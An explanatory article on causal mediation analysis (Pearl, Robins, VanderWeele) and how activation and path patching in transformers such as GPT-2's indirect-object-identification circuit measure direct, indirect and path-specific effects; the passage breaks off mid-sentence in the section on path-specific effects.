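# Direct, indirect and path-specific effects, and what path patching in transformers measures

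## What are direct and indirect effects, and what do they have to do with a transformer?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into an indirect effect, which passes through some intermediate variable, and a direct effect, which does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study people and policies. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, now apply the same ideas to the inner workings of language models. In a language model, the intermediate variables are lists of numbers that anyone with access to the model's weights can read and overwrite.

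Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill may act on the blood directly, but it also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which encourages it. A trial comparing women on the pill with women off it would measure both effects combined, and the result would depend on how likely the women were to become pregnant without the pill. The direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship, so it is the more useful number to apply to other populations.

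### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes. We can draw the model as a directed graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. Most of what follows needs only three variables: a cause A, an outcome Y, and a mediator M, which transmits part of A's effect on Y. The arrows run from A to M, from M to Y, and from A straight to Y. The last arrow is the mediator's bypass, a term for all routes from cause to outcome that avoid the mediator.

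An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the function that normally determines it and leaving all other functions unchanged. Y(a) and M(a) are the values that Y and M take when an intervention sets A to a and everything downstream responds as usual. Y(a, m) is the value of Y when an intervention sets both A to a and M to m, so that M no longer responds to A. If an intervention sets only A, the mediator M takes the value M(a), so Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)).

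Every effect is a comparison between two outcomes. If a' is the baseline value of the cause, the total effect is Y(a) − Y(a'). This difference varies between individuals in a population, and researchers usually report its average.

### Adding up the paths, and where the sum fails

The oldest way to divide a total effect is path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright invented. In a linear model, each arrow has one coefficient. Wright (1934) gave the rule that a correlation between two variables is the sum of contributions from all the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of the coefficients along it.

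Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, applies the rule to a school. A is an educational programme, M the amount of homework a student does, and Y the student's exam score:

M = αA + u_M

Y = βA + γM + u_Y

The two u terms stand for everything the model omits. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. Suppose the programme adds 2 hours of homework a week (α = 2), each hour adds 3 points (γ = 3), and the teaching itself adds 4 (β = 4). The total effect is 10 points, of which 6 come through homework. An analyst can calculate the 6 points by multiplying 2 by 3 or by subtracting the direct effect from the total.

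Both methods work only if each variable's effect is the same whatever the values of the others. Suppose an hour of homework adds one point more for students in the programme, because they know what to practise. Leaving out the u terms, Y is now 4A + 3M + AM, and the total effect is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 points. The programme's direct effect is 4 points with homework held at zero and 6 with homework held at 2 hours, so subtraction gives an indirect effect of 8 or 6. Multiplication also gives two answers, because 2 hours of homework add 6 points for a student outside the programme and 8 for a student inside it. The 2-point difference appears only when the programme and the homework change together, and the arithmetic gives no reason to assign it to one path or the other. Pearl gives a more extreme example in which the outcome requires both the treatment and the mediator, so the treatment has no effect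 when the mediator is held at zero.

### What holding a variable fixed can isolate

The direct effect nevertheless has a straightforward experimental meaning. The experimenter holds the mediator at some value m, changes A, and watches Y. Because the mediator is fixed, any change in Y must have come by the direct arrow. The procedure is also sound in a nonlinear model, but there the answer depends on m, so the experimenter has to say which value was used.

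No corresponding experiment isolates the indirect effect. The experimenter would have to block the direct arrow while leaving the mediated path open, but the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed, and holding A fixed blocks both paths. Pearl recounts that, for this reason, the concept of an indirect effect had seemed to lack operational meaning.

His solution was to leave the cause at baseline and change only the mediator, setting it to the value it would have taken under treatment. In the school example, a student stays out of the programme but does exactly the homework she would have done in it. Her score is written Y(a', M(a)), where a' means being out of the programme and a means being in it. Robins, Greenland and Pearl built their formal definitions from nested quantities like this one. Such quantities pose a serious problem when the subjects are people, because nobody can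 observe the same student both in and out of the programme. A researcher can, however, run a language model on one input and then on another as often as they like.

### A transformer as a causal model

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Much of the work on patching concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

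Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the position it writes to and a key at each position it may read from, and the match between query and keys determines how much attention each position receives. It then combines a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions. An MLP works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a nonlinear function. Neither replaces the residual stream. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, the heads h₁ to h₁₂ turn it into

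x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

and the MLP reads this sum and adds its own output in turn. At the end the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities for the next token. Before each of these reading steps the model also applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its size.

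A transformer fits the definition of a causal model. The prompt is the cause, the output of a head or an MLP can be a mediator, and a number computed from the logits is the outcome. No factors are omitted, because the model's code and weights define all the functions, and the same prompt always gives the same logits.

No mediator in a transformer carries the whole effect, because each component only adds to the residual stream, and whatever was already there continues past it to later layers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) conclude that every mediator in a transformer has a bypass by construction, and that for an attention head the bypass includes the other heads in its layer. At each of the twelve layers in GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of twelve attention heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. This gives 26¹²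 paths from embedding to logits, close to 10¹⁷, not counting the choice of token positions.

Wright's rule does not hold for these paths in GPT-2, though it nearly does in a much simpler model. Elhage and colleagues took a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP and no layer normalisation, and multiplied out its equations. This gave the logits as a sum with one term for each end-to-end path: the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and one path through each head. Even there, each head's attention pattern depends on the tokens in the prompt, so its "coefficient" changes with the input. In GPT-2, the MLPs add more nonlinearities. Layer normalisation also makes each component's effect depend on the others, because a head that makes the residual stream larger shrinks every other component's share of what the next component receives. We should therefore expect the disputed points from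 the school example to arise routinely here.

### Patching, on one pair of prompts

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The outcome measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream and because components that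 merely raise the logits of both names don't affect it.

A patching experiment compares a clean prompt, a in the notation above, with a corrupted prompt, a'. Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", while keeping the grammar the same. The outcome is still "Mary" minus "John", but the model has little reason to prefer either because neither name now occurs in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead changed only the repeated name, so that Mary does the giving and "John" becomes the right answer. Patching can only find components that respond to differences between the two prompts. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition, so patching can find components that detect a repeated name.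 Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompt still repeats a name, but the repeated name is "Mary" instead of "John".

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores the output of, say, a single head. She then runs it on the other prompt, overwrites that head's output with the stored value, and lets every later component recompute. There are two directions:

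| Operation | Prompt in the patched run | Value patched in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a')) |

We measure how far the outcome rises above Y(a') after denoising, or falls below Y(a) after noising. Zhang and Nanda use denoising and divide the rise by the total effect, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery of the clean behaviour.

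Denoising produces the kind of nested quantity that we cannot observe in a student. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose that a later component works only if two heads both supply the right signal. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If either signal is enough on its own, denoising either head restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it. In their terms, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

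Real heads show both patterns. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that they hold responsible for it, made up of 26 heads in seven groups. To do so they used path patching, a refinement in which only chosen paths carry the other prompt's values. In the Mary and John prompt the groups do the following:

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
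- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat and where it stood before.
- Induction heads produce the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John", where the previous-token heads have left their mark.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
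- Name movers attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.
- Negative name movers also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers do little of this copying normally, and take it over when a researcher disables the name movers.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, so the groups are not unique to the smallest GPT-2. One notable difference is that the active negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated subject, so it helps the model by lowering that subject's logit.

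The backup heads were a surprise, because the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the heads that write the answer. The direction of a patch can matter just as much for a single head. For head 9.9, a name mover in layer 9, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an average effect on the logit difference of 2.575 by denoising and 0.294 by noising, on the same 1,000 pairs of prompts. Neither figure is an experimental mistake. They measure different effects, so "the effect of head 9.9" is ambiguous. Which effect does a researcher measure when she patches a component, or a path between components?

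## How did Robins, Greenland and Pearl define controlled and natural effects?

In the school example, the direct and the indirect effect each had two values, because the programme and the homework interacted. Epidemiologists and computer scientists dealt with this by defining several effects in place of two, each as a difference between two exactly specified outcomes. We can compute all of them on one small model. The input A is 0 or 1. It feeds a mediator M and a bypass B, which both simply equal A, and the outcome is

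Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM.

The baseline a' is 0 and the treatment a is 1. If we override M and let B follow the input, four outcomes are possible:

| | M = 0 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A = 1 | 2 | 9 |

Without an override, the model produces only 0 or 9, so the total effect is 9. The outcomes 2 and 3 occur only when someone intervenes on M. Each direct or indirect effect below is the difference between two entries in this table.

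### Fixing the mediator at a chosen value

The experiment that holds the mediator at a value m and changes only the cause measures the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Y(a, m) − Y(a', m).

In the model, the controlled direct effect is 2 when m = 0 and 6 when m = 1. In a population, researchers average this effect over people, and they can measure the average directly in a trial that randomises both the cause and the mediator.

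Pearl calls such questions prescriptive, because the researcher prescribes the mediator's value. In his example, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the pain, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs to know two controlled direct effects: the drug's effect if everyone takes aspirin and its effect if no one does.

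Sometimes it makes no sense to prescribe a value of m. Van der Laan and Petersen (2004), in *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies*, consider HIV drugs, which raise a patient's count of CD4 immune cells partly by reducing the amount of virus in the blood (the viral load) and perhaps partly in other ways. Doctors have no other means of setting the viral load, so the drugs' effect "with viral load held at a specified level" doesn't correspond to any treatment they could give. It still makes sense to ask how much the drugs would raise the CD4 count if they left each patient's viral load unchanged.

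### Pure and total effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, supplied a definition for that question. They let the mediator keep the value it would have had at baseline, whatever that value is for each person, as if something had blocked the cause's influence on it. They called the resulting effect the pure direct effect. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, list it with its three companions:

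- Pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 2 − 0 = 2
- Total indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = 9 − 2 = 7
- Pure indirect effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 3 − 0 = 3
- Total direct effect = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) = 9 − 3 = 6

If we switch the bypass first, the outcome rises by 2 (the pure direct effect), and switching the mediator then adds 7 (the total indirect effect). If we switch the mediator first, the outcome rises by 3 (the pure indirect effect), and switching the bypass then adds 6 (the total direct effect). In either order, the two effects sum to the total effect, which is the rise from 0 to 9.

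A pure effect comes from switching one route while the other is still at baseline, so the term 4BM stays at zero. A total effect comes from switching one route when the other already carries the treatment, so it includes the 4. The two pure effects therefore add up to 5 and the two total effects to 13, while the overall effect is 9. The 4 is the mediated interaction, which equals the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect (7 − 3) and also the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect (6 − 2). Without the 4BM term, pure and total effects would be equal, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the overall effect, as in traditional path analysis.

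### Pearl's natural effects

Pearl adopted the pure direct effect in 2001 and renamed it the natural direct effect, as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. His natural indirect effect is the same as the pure indirect effect. He calls the questions behind these effects descriptive because the researcher accepts whatever relation exists between treatment and mediator and asks how much each route contributes.

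The natural (descriptive) direct effect can be zero when the controlled (prescriptive) one is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if she is given a drug, and the drug helps her only if she takes aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero because she takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. Her controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor fixes her aspirin at a normal dose.

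He also argues that natural effects matter to decision-makers. Suppose the manufacturer can remove the ingredient that causes the headaches. Patients will keep taking aspirin for other reasons, in varying amounts, and the company wants to know how well the new drug will work for them. No single value of m describes all these patients, so the company needs the natural direct effect.

In a study of hiring, let a' be male, a be female and M be qualifications. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if men instead acquired the qualifications women have. The same distinction applies to a firm that conceals a decision from a competitor, or bluffs the competitor into believing in a decision it has not taken. Each example involves disabling a path while leaving the variables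 free to vary, and Pearl also used this idea to define effects along longer paths.

The two vocabularies match as follows:

| Formula | Robins and colleagues | Pearl | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | controlled direct effect | controlled direct effect | 2 at m = 0, 6 at m = 1 |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | pure direct effect | natural direct effect | 2 |
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect | 3 |
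| Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | total direct effect | minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change | 6 |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | total indirect effect | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | 7 |

The reverse change starts with the cause at a and moves it to a'. To get its natural indirect effect, we swap a and a' in the definition, which gives Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), or 2 − 9 = −7. Now subtract this from the natural direct effect of the original change:

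[Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a)] = Y(a) − Y(a').

The nested term cancels and leaves the total effect. This gives Pearl's identity, in which the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 2 − (−7) = 9. The total effect also equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, 3 − (−6) = 9. Pearl concedes that the identity looks strange. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so subtracting the reverse effect is the same as adding the forward one, and the total effect is the familiar sum of the direct and indirect effects.

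Swapping treatment and baseline therefore turns a pure effect into a total effect with the opposite sign. When there is interaction, the choice of baseline is thus substantive.

### One name for two quantities

Later authors use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Some follow Pearl's definition, which gives 3 in the model, and others mean the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which is 7.

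The second usage is common. Van der Laan and Petersen define "the indirect effect" as Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) and credit this to Pearl as well as to Robins and Greenland, although Pearl's 2001 paper gives the pure version. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, an applied study, adds the mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect to get its natural indirect effect. *Causal mediation analysis*, an introduction for people who work in practice and policy, presents the natural direct and indirect effects as adding up to the total effect. In general, this is true only under the second definition.

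The additive definition is attractive because its parts sum to the total effect. A researcher can report that 7/9 of the effect, or 78%, is mediated and 22% is not. If both effects are pure, the mediated share is 33%, the direct share is 22%, and the remaining 44% belongs to neither. In 2014 Pearl objected that the additive definition is redundant, since it is the total effect minus something already known, and that it describes a change in the opposite direction from the one the direct effect describes. He still interpreted the quantity obtained by subtraction as the part of the effect for which mediation is necessary, and his own natural indirect effect as the part for which mediation is sufficient. Both numbers are legitimate, but a reader who compares "natural indirect effects" across papers has to check the formulas first, unless the papers use the names "pure" and "total".

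### VanderWeele's decompositions

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the missing 4 a place of its own. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers usually take as the indirect effect splits into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. The total effect then has three parts:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction,

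or 9 = 2 + 3 + 4. The mediated interaction has its own formula, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes in terms of nested outcomes. Grouped into two direct effects, it reads:

[Y(a) − Y(a', M(a))] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] = 6 − 2 = 4.

This is how much the cause's direct effect grows when the mediator moves from its baseline value to its treated value.

In some systems, the whole effect comes from the mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins affect the disease without the other. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the patient recovers. The total direct and total indirect effects each equal the whole effect,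 so a researcher could report with equal justification that the proteins mediate none of it or all of it.

VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, went a step further and split the pure direct effect as well. The analyst chooses a reference value for the mediator, m*, and obtains four components:

| Component | Formula | What the component is due to | m* = 0 | m* = 1 |
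|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*) | neither mediation nor interaction | 2 | 6 |
| Reference interaction | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') − Y(a, m*) + Y(a', m*) | interaction only | 0 | −4 |
| Mediated interaction | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') | both | 4 | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | mediation only | 3 | 3 |

The reference interaction is easiest to understand in a person whose mediator is present with or without treatment. Suppose M is 1 for her either way, and treatment raises her outcome from 3 to 9. With m* = 0, the controlled direct effect accounts for 2 of the 6 points, and the reference interaction accounts for the other 4, which depend on the mediator being present. None of the effect is mediated, because treatment didn't change her mediator. In the stroke study, the mediator is wider venules (venules are small vessels that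 carry blood towards the veins). The reference interaction concerns smokers whose venules would have been wide even if they hadn't smoked, and the mediated interaction concerns venules that smoking widened.

The choice of m* affects only the first two rows, which always sum to the pure direct effect. At m* = 1, the reference interaction of −4 corrects for measuring the controlled effect at a mediator value that does not occur at baseline. The mediated interaction stays at 4. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) note that statisticians often regard mediated interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry clinical information. One reason to agree is that blocking either route removes it, so a doctor who can act on only one will still prevent that part of the harm.

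### Why nobody can observe Y(a, M(a')) in a person

The effects defined so far can be calculated with arithmetic when the model is known. For people, nobody has the table of four outcomes, and Robins and Greenland showed how little we can learn about it from an ordinary study.

They found that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. In the school example, an analyst might compare students inside and outside the programme who did the same amount of homework. Those outside did it without the programme's encouragement, so they may well be more motivated, and their higher scores would make the programme's teaching look worse than it is.

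Randomising the cause doesn't separate the two effects either, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both treatments in turn. If the researchers can also block the mediator, and assign the blocking at random, they can separate the effects provided that the cause and mediator never interact. If the two do interact, this trial can't separate the effects, but it still measures how much of the harm the researchers could prevent by controlling the mediator. In the model, that is 7 out of 9 if they hold M at 0.

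To observe Y(a, M(a')), a researcher would have to record a person's mediator at baseline, then give the same person the treatment while setting her mediator to the recorded value. This is usually impossible for the same reason that the student cannot be both in and out of the programme. Robins and colleagues call such outcomes cross-world because they combine what happens under two incompatible treatments, and say they can be observed only in the rare cases where a valid crossover experiment is feasible. Such an experiment is always feasible with a language model.

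Averages over many people don't solve the problem by themselves. Suppose the model now describes a population in which people differ. Under treatment everyone's mediator is 1. Without treatment it is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. The coefficient on BM, which was 4, is now 8 for half the people and 0 for the rest, so that its average is still 4. What matters is which half is which:

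- If the people with the coefficient of 8 are those whose untreated mediator is 1, Y(a, M(a')) is 13 for them and 2 for everyone else, 7.5 on average. The average of Y(a') is 1.5, so the pure direct effect is 6.
- If they are those whose untreated mediator is 0, Y(a, M(a')) is 2 for them and 5 for everyone else, 3.5 on average, and the pure direct effect is 2.

No trial that randomises A, M or both can distinguish these populations. Such a trial can't measure a person's coefficient at baseline, because B is 0, and if the person is treated, it can't measure what their mediator would have been without treatment.

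### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

An analyst who wants a single number has to assume something about how the outcome in one world is related to the mediator in the other. The usual assumption, cross-world independence, is that for every value m, the outcome Y(a, m) is statistically independent of the baseline mediator M(a'). In the population above, this would mean that the coefficient is independent of the untreated mediator. Pearl requires this independence only within groups of people who share measured background characteristics, such as age.

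With E for an average and P for a probability, the derivation takes three steps. First, sort people by their baseline mediator:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] P(M(a') = m).

Second, use cross-world independence to drop the condition, which turns the first factor into E[Y(a, m)]. Third, if nothing else confounds the relations between cause, mediator and outcome, replace both factors with quantities from ordinary data: the average outcome among people who had treatment a and mediator m, and the frequency of m among people at baseline. Subtracting the baseline average gives Pearl's mediation formula for the natural direct effect:

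NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | a', m)] P(m | a').

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs at baseline. In the population above, the controlled direct effects average 2 at m = 0 and 6 at m = 1, each with weight ½, so the formula gives 4. The true value was 6 in one version of the population and 2 in the other. (The same sum is also the exact effect of a different intervention, one that gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from the baseline distribution.) The corresponding formula for the natural indirect effect keeps the cause at baseline and changes only the weights:

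NIE = Σₘ E(Y | a', m) [P(m | a) − P(m | a')].

Other assumptions also yield the mediation formula. Robins and Greenland had assumed no interaction, which makes the controlled direct effect the same at every m and equal to the pure direct effect. Van der Laan and Petersen consider both this assumption and Pearl's condition very restrictive. They show that the formula also holds if each person's direct effect at a fixed m, rather than her outcome, is independent of her baseline mediator, given her background characteristics. They argue that this condition is typically easier to satisfy, although, like Pearl's, it concerns a relation between two worlds.

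It's also possible to assume nothing across worlds and accept a range. Robins and Richardson worked out the narrowest range that the data allow when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables. For each m, the share of people who have both M(a') = m and Y(a, m) = 1 is at least

max{0, P(M(a') = m) + P(Y(a, m) = 1) − 1}

and at most the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding these limits for m = 0 and m = 1, and subtracting P(Y(a') = 1), bounds the pure direct effect. Suppose that half the people have the mediator at baseline, that under treatment 20% fall ill without the mediator and 90% with it, and that 10% fall ill at baseline. The pure direct effect then lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The mediation formula gives 0.45, and cross-world independence is what licenses the extra precision.

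### Can an experiment test the assumption?

Pearl considers the assumption a version of one that researchers routinely make, that the mediator and outcome have no unmeasured common cause. In his models, the omitted factors that influence the mediator are independent of those that influence the outcome. Only the first set makes M(a') vary between people, and only the second makes Y(a, m) vary, so M(a') and Y(a, m) are independent for all values of a and a'. He also blames earlier pessimism about natural effects for researchers' neglect of them from 1992 to 2001.

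Robins and colleagues reply that the familiar requirement, that the mediator M and the outcome have no common cause, concerns one world at a time and can be checked in a trial. Researchers randomise A and M together and compare the outcomes with those of people who reached the same value of M on their own. If the outcomes differ, M and the outcome had a common cause. The cross-world part of the assumption has no such check, and their hypothetical study of river blindness shows that it can fail even when the familiar requirement holds.

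In that study, some villagers join a trial that assigns the drug ivermectin at random, while others choose whether to buy it from local shops. The drug sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eyes. A clinic treats this reaction, but only for trial members. Let A be trial membership, M taking ivermectin and Y poor vision. People also differ in how inclined they are to seek medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination affects who takes the drug but not who gets treated for the reaction, because no clinic is available. Inside the trial, it affects who uses the clinic but not who takes the drug, because the drug is assigned at random. M and Y therefore have no common cause in either world taken alone.

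The pure direct effect here is the effect of having the clinic when people take ivermectin as they would have chosen to outside the trial. People who choose the drug are also the most likely to visit the clinic, so M(a') and Y(a, m) are related, and the mediation formula gives the wrong answer. An analyst who knew only A, M and Y could randomise both A and M and would not detect the problem.

Robins and Richardson describe an objection based on this. Critics with a strict view of science hold that the theory behind an estimate is not scientific if no possible intervention on the variables in the model could show that the estimate is wrong. Robins and Richardson don't fully endorse the objection. They point out that many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or infeasible, and that even a real trial rests on untested assumptions, such as that its subjects resemble the wider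 population. These points weaken the contrast between testable and untestable effects, but in the river blindness case an analyst could still be wrong and never find out from experiments on A and M.

Robins and Richardson's own reply starts from the stories Pearl uses to defend natural effects. In these stories, such as the one about the drug without the headache, someone intervenes on the treatment, not the mediator. They concluded that such a story contains a larger causal model, in which the treatment has components that people could set separately.

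Robins and colleagues develop this with an example about cigarettes. A is smoking, M is high blood pressure and Y is a heart attack. Smoking delivers nicotine, N, and everything else in the smoke, O. In existing data the two always occur together, so N = O = A. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances do not affect blood pressure. A person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has N = 0 and O = 1. Her blood pressure is what it would be if she did not smoke, but the other substances affect her as they would if she smoked. Her outcome is therefore Y(a, M(a')), so an ordinary intervention can produce this cross-world outcome.

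The model Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM already has this form. If we split the input into one part that feeds B and another that feeds M, and set the first to 1 and the second to 0, the outcome is 2, which matches the definition of Y(a, M(a')).

If blood pressure and heart attacks also have no unmeasured common cause in the larger model, the mediation formula predicts the average outcome for nicotine-free smokers from data in which nobody has smoked such a cigarette. The formula takes the outcome at each level of blood pressure from smokers and the distribution of blood pressure from people who have quit. Once the cigarette is on sale, researchers can test the prediction, and possibly refute it, by assigning the cigarette at random.

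The reply works only where the components are real. Giving A two names does not create a new experiment, and Robins and Richardson say that looking for separable components sometimes shows that the required intervention is "quite a stretch". The mediation formula can still be wrong when the components are real, but an experiment on them can reveal the error. In the river blindness study, the clinic is one component of trial membership, and researchers could open it to villagers outside the trial, telling them about it only after they had decided whether to take ivermectin. The outcomes would directly show the pure direct effect and reveal the influence of people's inclination to seek care, which no experiment on A and M could detect.

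## How is an effect along chosen paths defined, and when can experiments reveal it?

In the nicotine example, smoking affects the heart by two separate routes, and one mediator is enough to tell them apart. Most systems have more routes, which overlap because one mediator affects another, and a researcher may want the effect along only some of them. A path-specific effect is the effect transmitted along selected paths while all other paths carry baseline values. Pearl defined these effects in 2001, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which of them experiments can reveal.

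### Blocking arrows

The definition starts from the causal graph. The researcher chooses which arrows to keep, and these arrows form the effect subgraph, g. All other arrows are blocked. Blocking an arrow does not delete it. The variable at its head still receives a value from the variable at its tail, but always the baseline value. The effect is then found in three steps:

1. Set the cause to a' in the original model and record the value of every variable.
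2. Rewrite the function of each variable that has a blocked incoming arrow. If V = f(C, D, u), where C stands for the parents on kept arrows, D for the parents on blocked arrows and u for omitted factors, the new function is V = f(C, D(a'), u). D(a') is the value recorded in step 1.
3. In the rewritten model, change the cause from a' to a and measure the change in the outcome.

The g-specific effect is therefore the total effect in the rewritten model. The rewritten and original models give the same outcome at a', so the effect equals the rewritten model's outcome at a, minus Y(a').

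We can apply this to the previous section's model, Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM, where B and M both equal A and the baseline is 0. Blocking the arrow from M to Y fixes M at 0 in the outcome's function, which leaves Y = 2B and a pure direct effect of 2. Blocking the arrow from B to Y instead leaves Y = 3M and a pure indirect effect of 3. When the cause also has a direct arrow to the outcome, Pearl's natural direct effect keeps only that arrow, and his natural indirect effect keeps all the others.

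Both results exclude the mediated interaction of 4, as pure effects always do. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) extends the terms "pure" and "total" to any set of paths. The pure effect along the chosen paths and the total effect along the remaining ones always add up to the whole effect, just as with a single mediator.

### Antibiotics and painkillers

Avin and colleagues illustrate the definition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their example it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which patients take painkillers. The graph has these arrows:

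- from AZT (A) to pneumonia (P), headaches (H) and survival (S)
- from pneumonia to antibiotics (B, which no longer stands for a bypass) and to survival
- from headaches to painkillers (K)
- from antibiotics and from painkillers to survival

The effect AZT would have on survival if it had no side effects is the natural direct effect, and the effect of the side effects alone is the natural indirect effect. Other questions fit neither definition. Suppose doctors suspect that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. They might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have done without AZT, and compare this with the total effect. To define this quantity, we block the arrow from antibiotics to survival and keep all the others. The outcome under AZT is then

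S(a, P(a), B(P(a')), K(H(a))).

In this expression, survival depends directly on P(a), the pneumonia a patient has with AZT, and through antibiotics on P(a'), the pneumonia she would have had without it. To find the average outcome, we need to know how often each combination of the two values occurs in the same patient. We can't learn this from any experiment, because each patient either gets AZT or doesn't.

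Avin and colleagues prove the point by constructing two models that agree in every possible experiment and disagree about the effect. Their construction can be restated for a simplified AZT example. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, whose pneumonia depends on AZT in one of two ways:

| Kind of patient | Version 1: without AZT | Version 1: with AZT | Version 2: without AZT | Version 2: with AZT |
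|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Second | healthy | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia |
| Third | healthy | pneumonia | healthy | healthy |

In both versions, a third of patients have pneumonia without AZT and two thirds have it with AZT. Suppose also that doctors give antibiotics to exactly the patients who have pneumonia, that pneumonia is always fatal without them, and that AZT has no other effect. Everyone survives with or without AZT, so AZT's total effect on survival is zero.

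If patients take AZT but receive antibiotics as if they hadn't, those who die are the ones who get pneumonia with AZT but would not without it. They are two thirds of all patients in version 1 and one third in version 2. An experimenter could assign any combination of AZT, pneumonia and antibiotics to any number of patients and would get the same results in both versions. For example, if she withheld antibiotics from everyone on AZT, two thirds would die in either version.

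The painkiller version asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers only as they would have done without it. Here the outcome under AZT is

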